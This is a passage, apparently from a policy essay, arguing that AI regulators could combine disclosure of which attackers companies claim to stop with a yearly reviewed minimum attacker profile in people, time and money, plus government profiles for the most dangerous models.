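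The four designs can work together, and the objections above apply much more strongly to rules that specify a detailed or extremely capable attacker than to rules that set a modest minimum. A regulator could start by requiring companies to disclose which attackers they claim to stop. It could then set a minimum, expressed as the attacker's people, time and money, that the better safeguards already meet, and review it every year. It could add government profiles for the few models that might help a state or a well-funded group. Without the disclosures, the regulator would largely be guessing at the right minimum. If it stopped at disclosure, the company with the weakest safeguards could still choose the weakest attacker.
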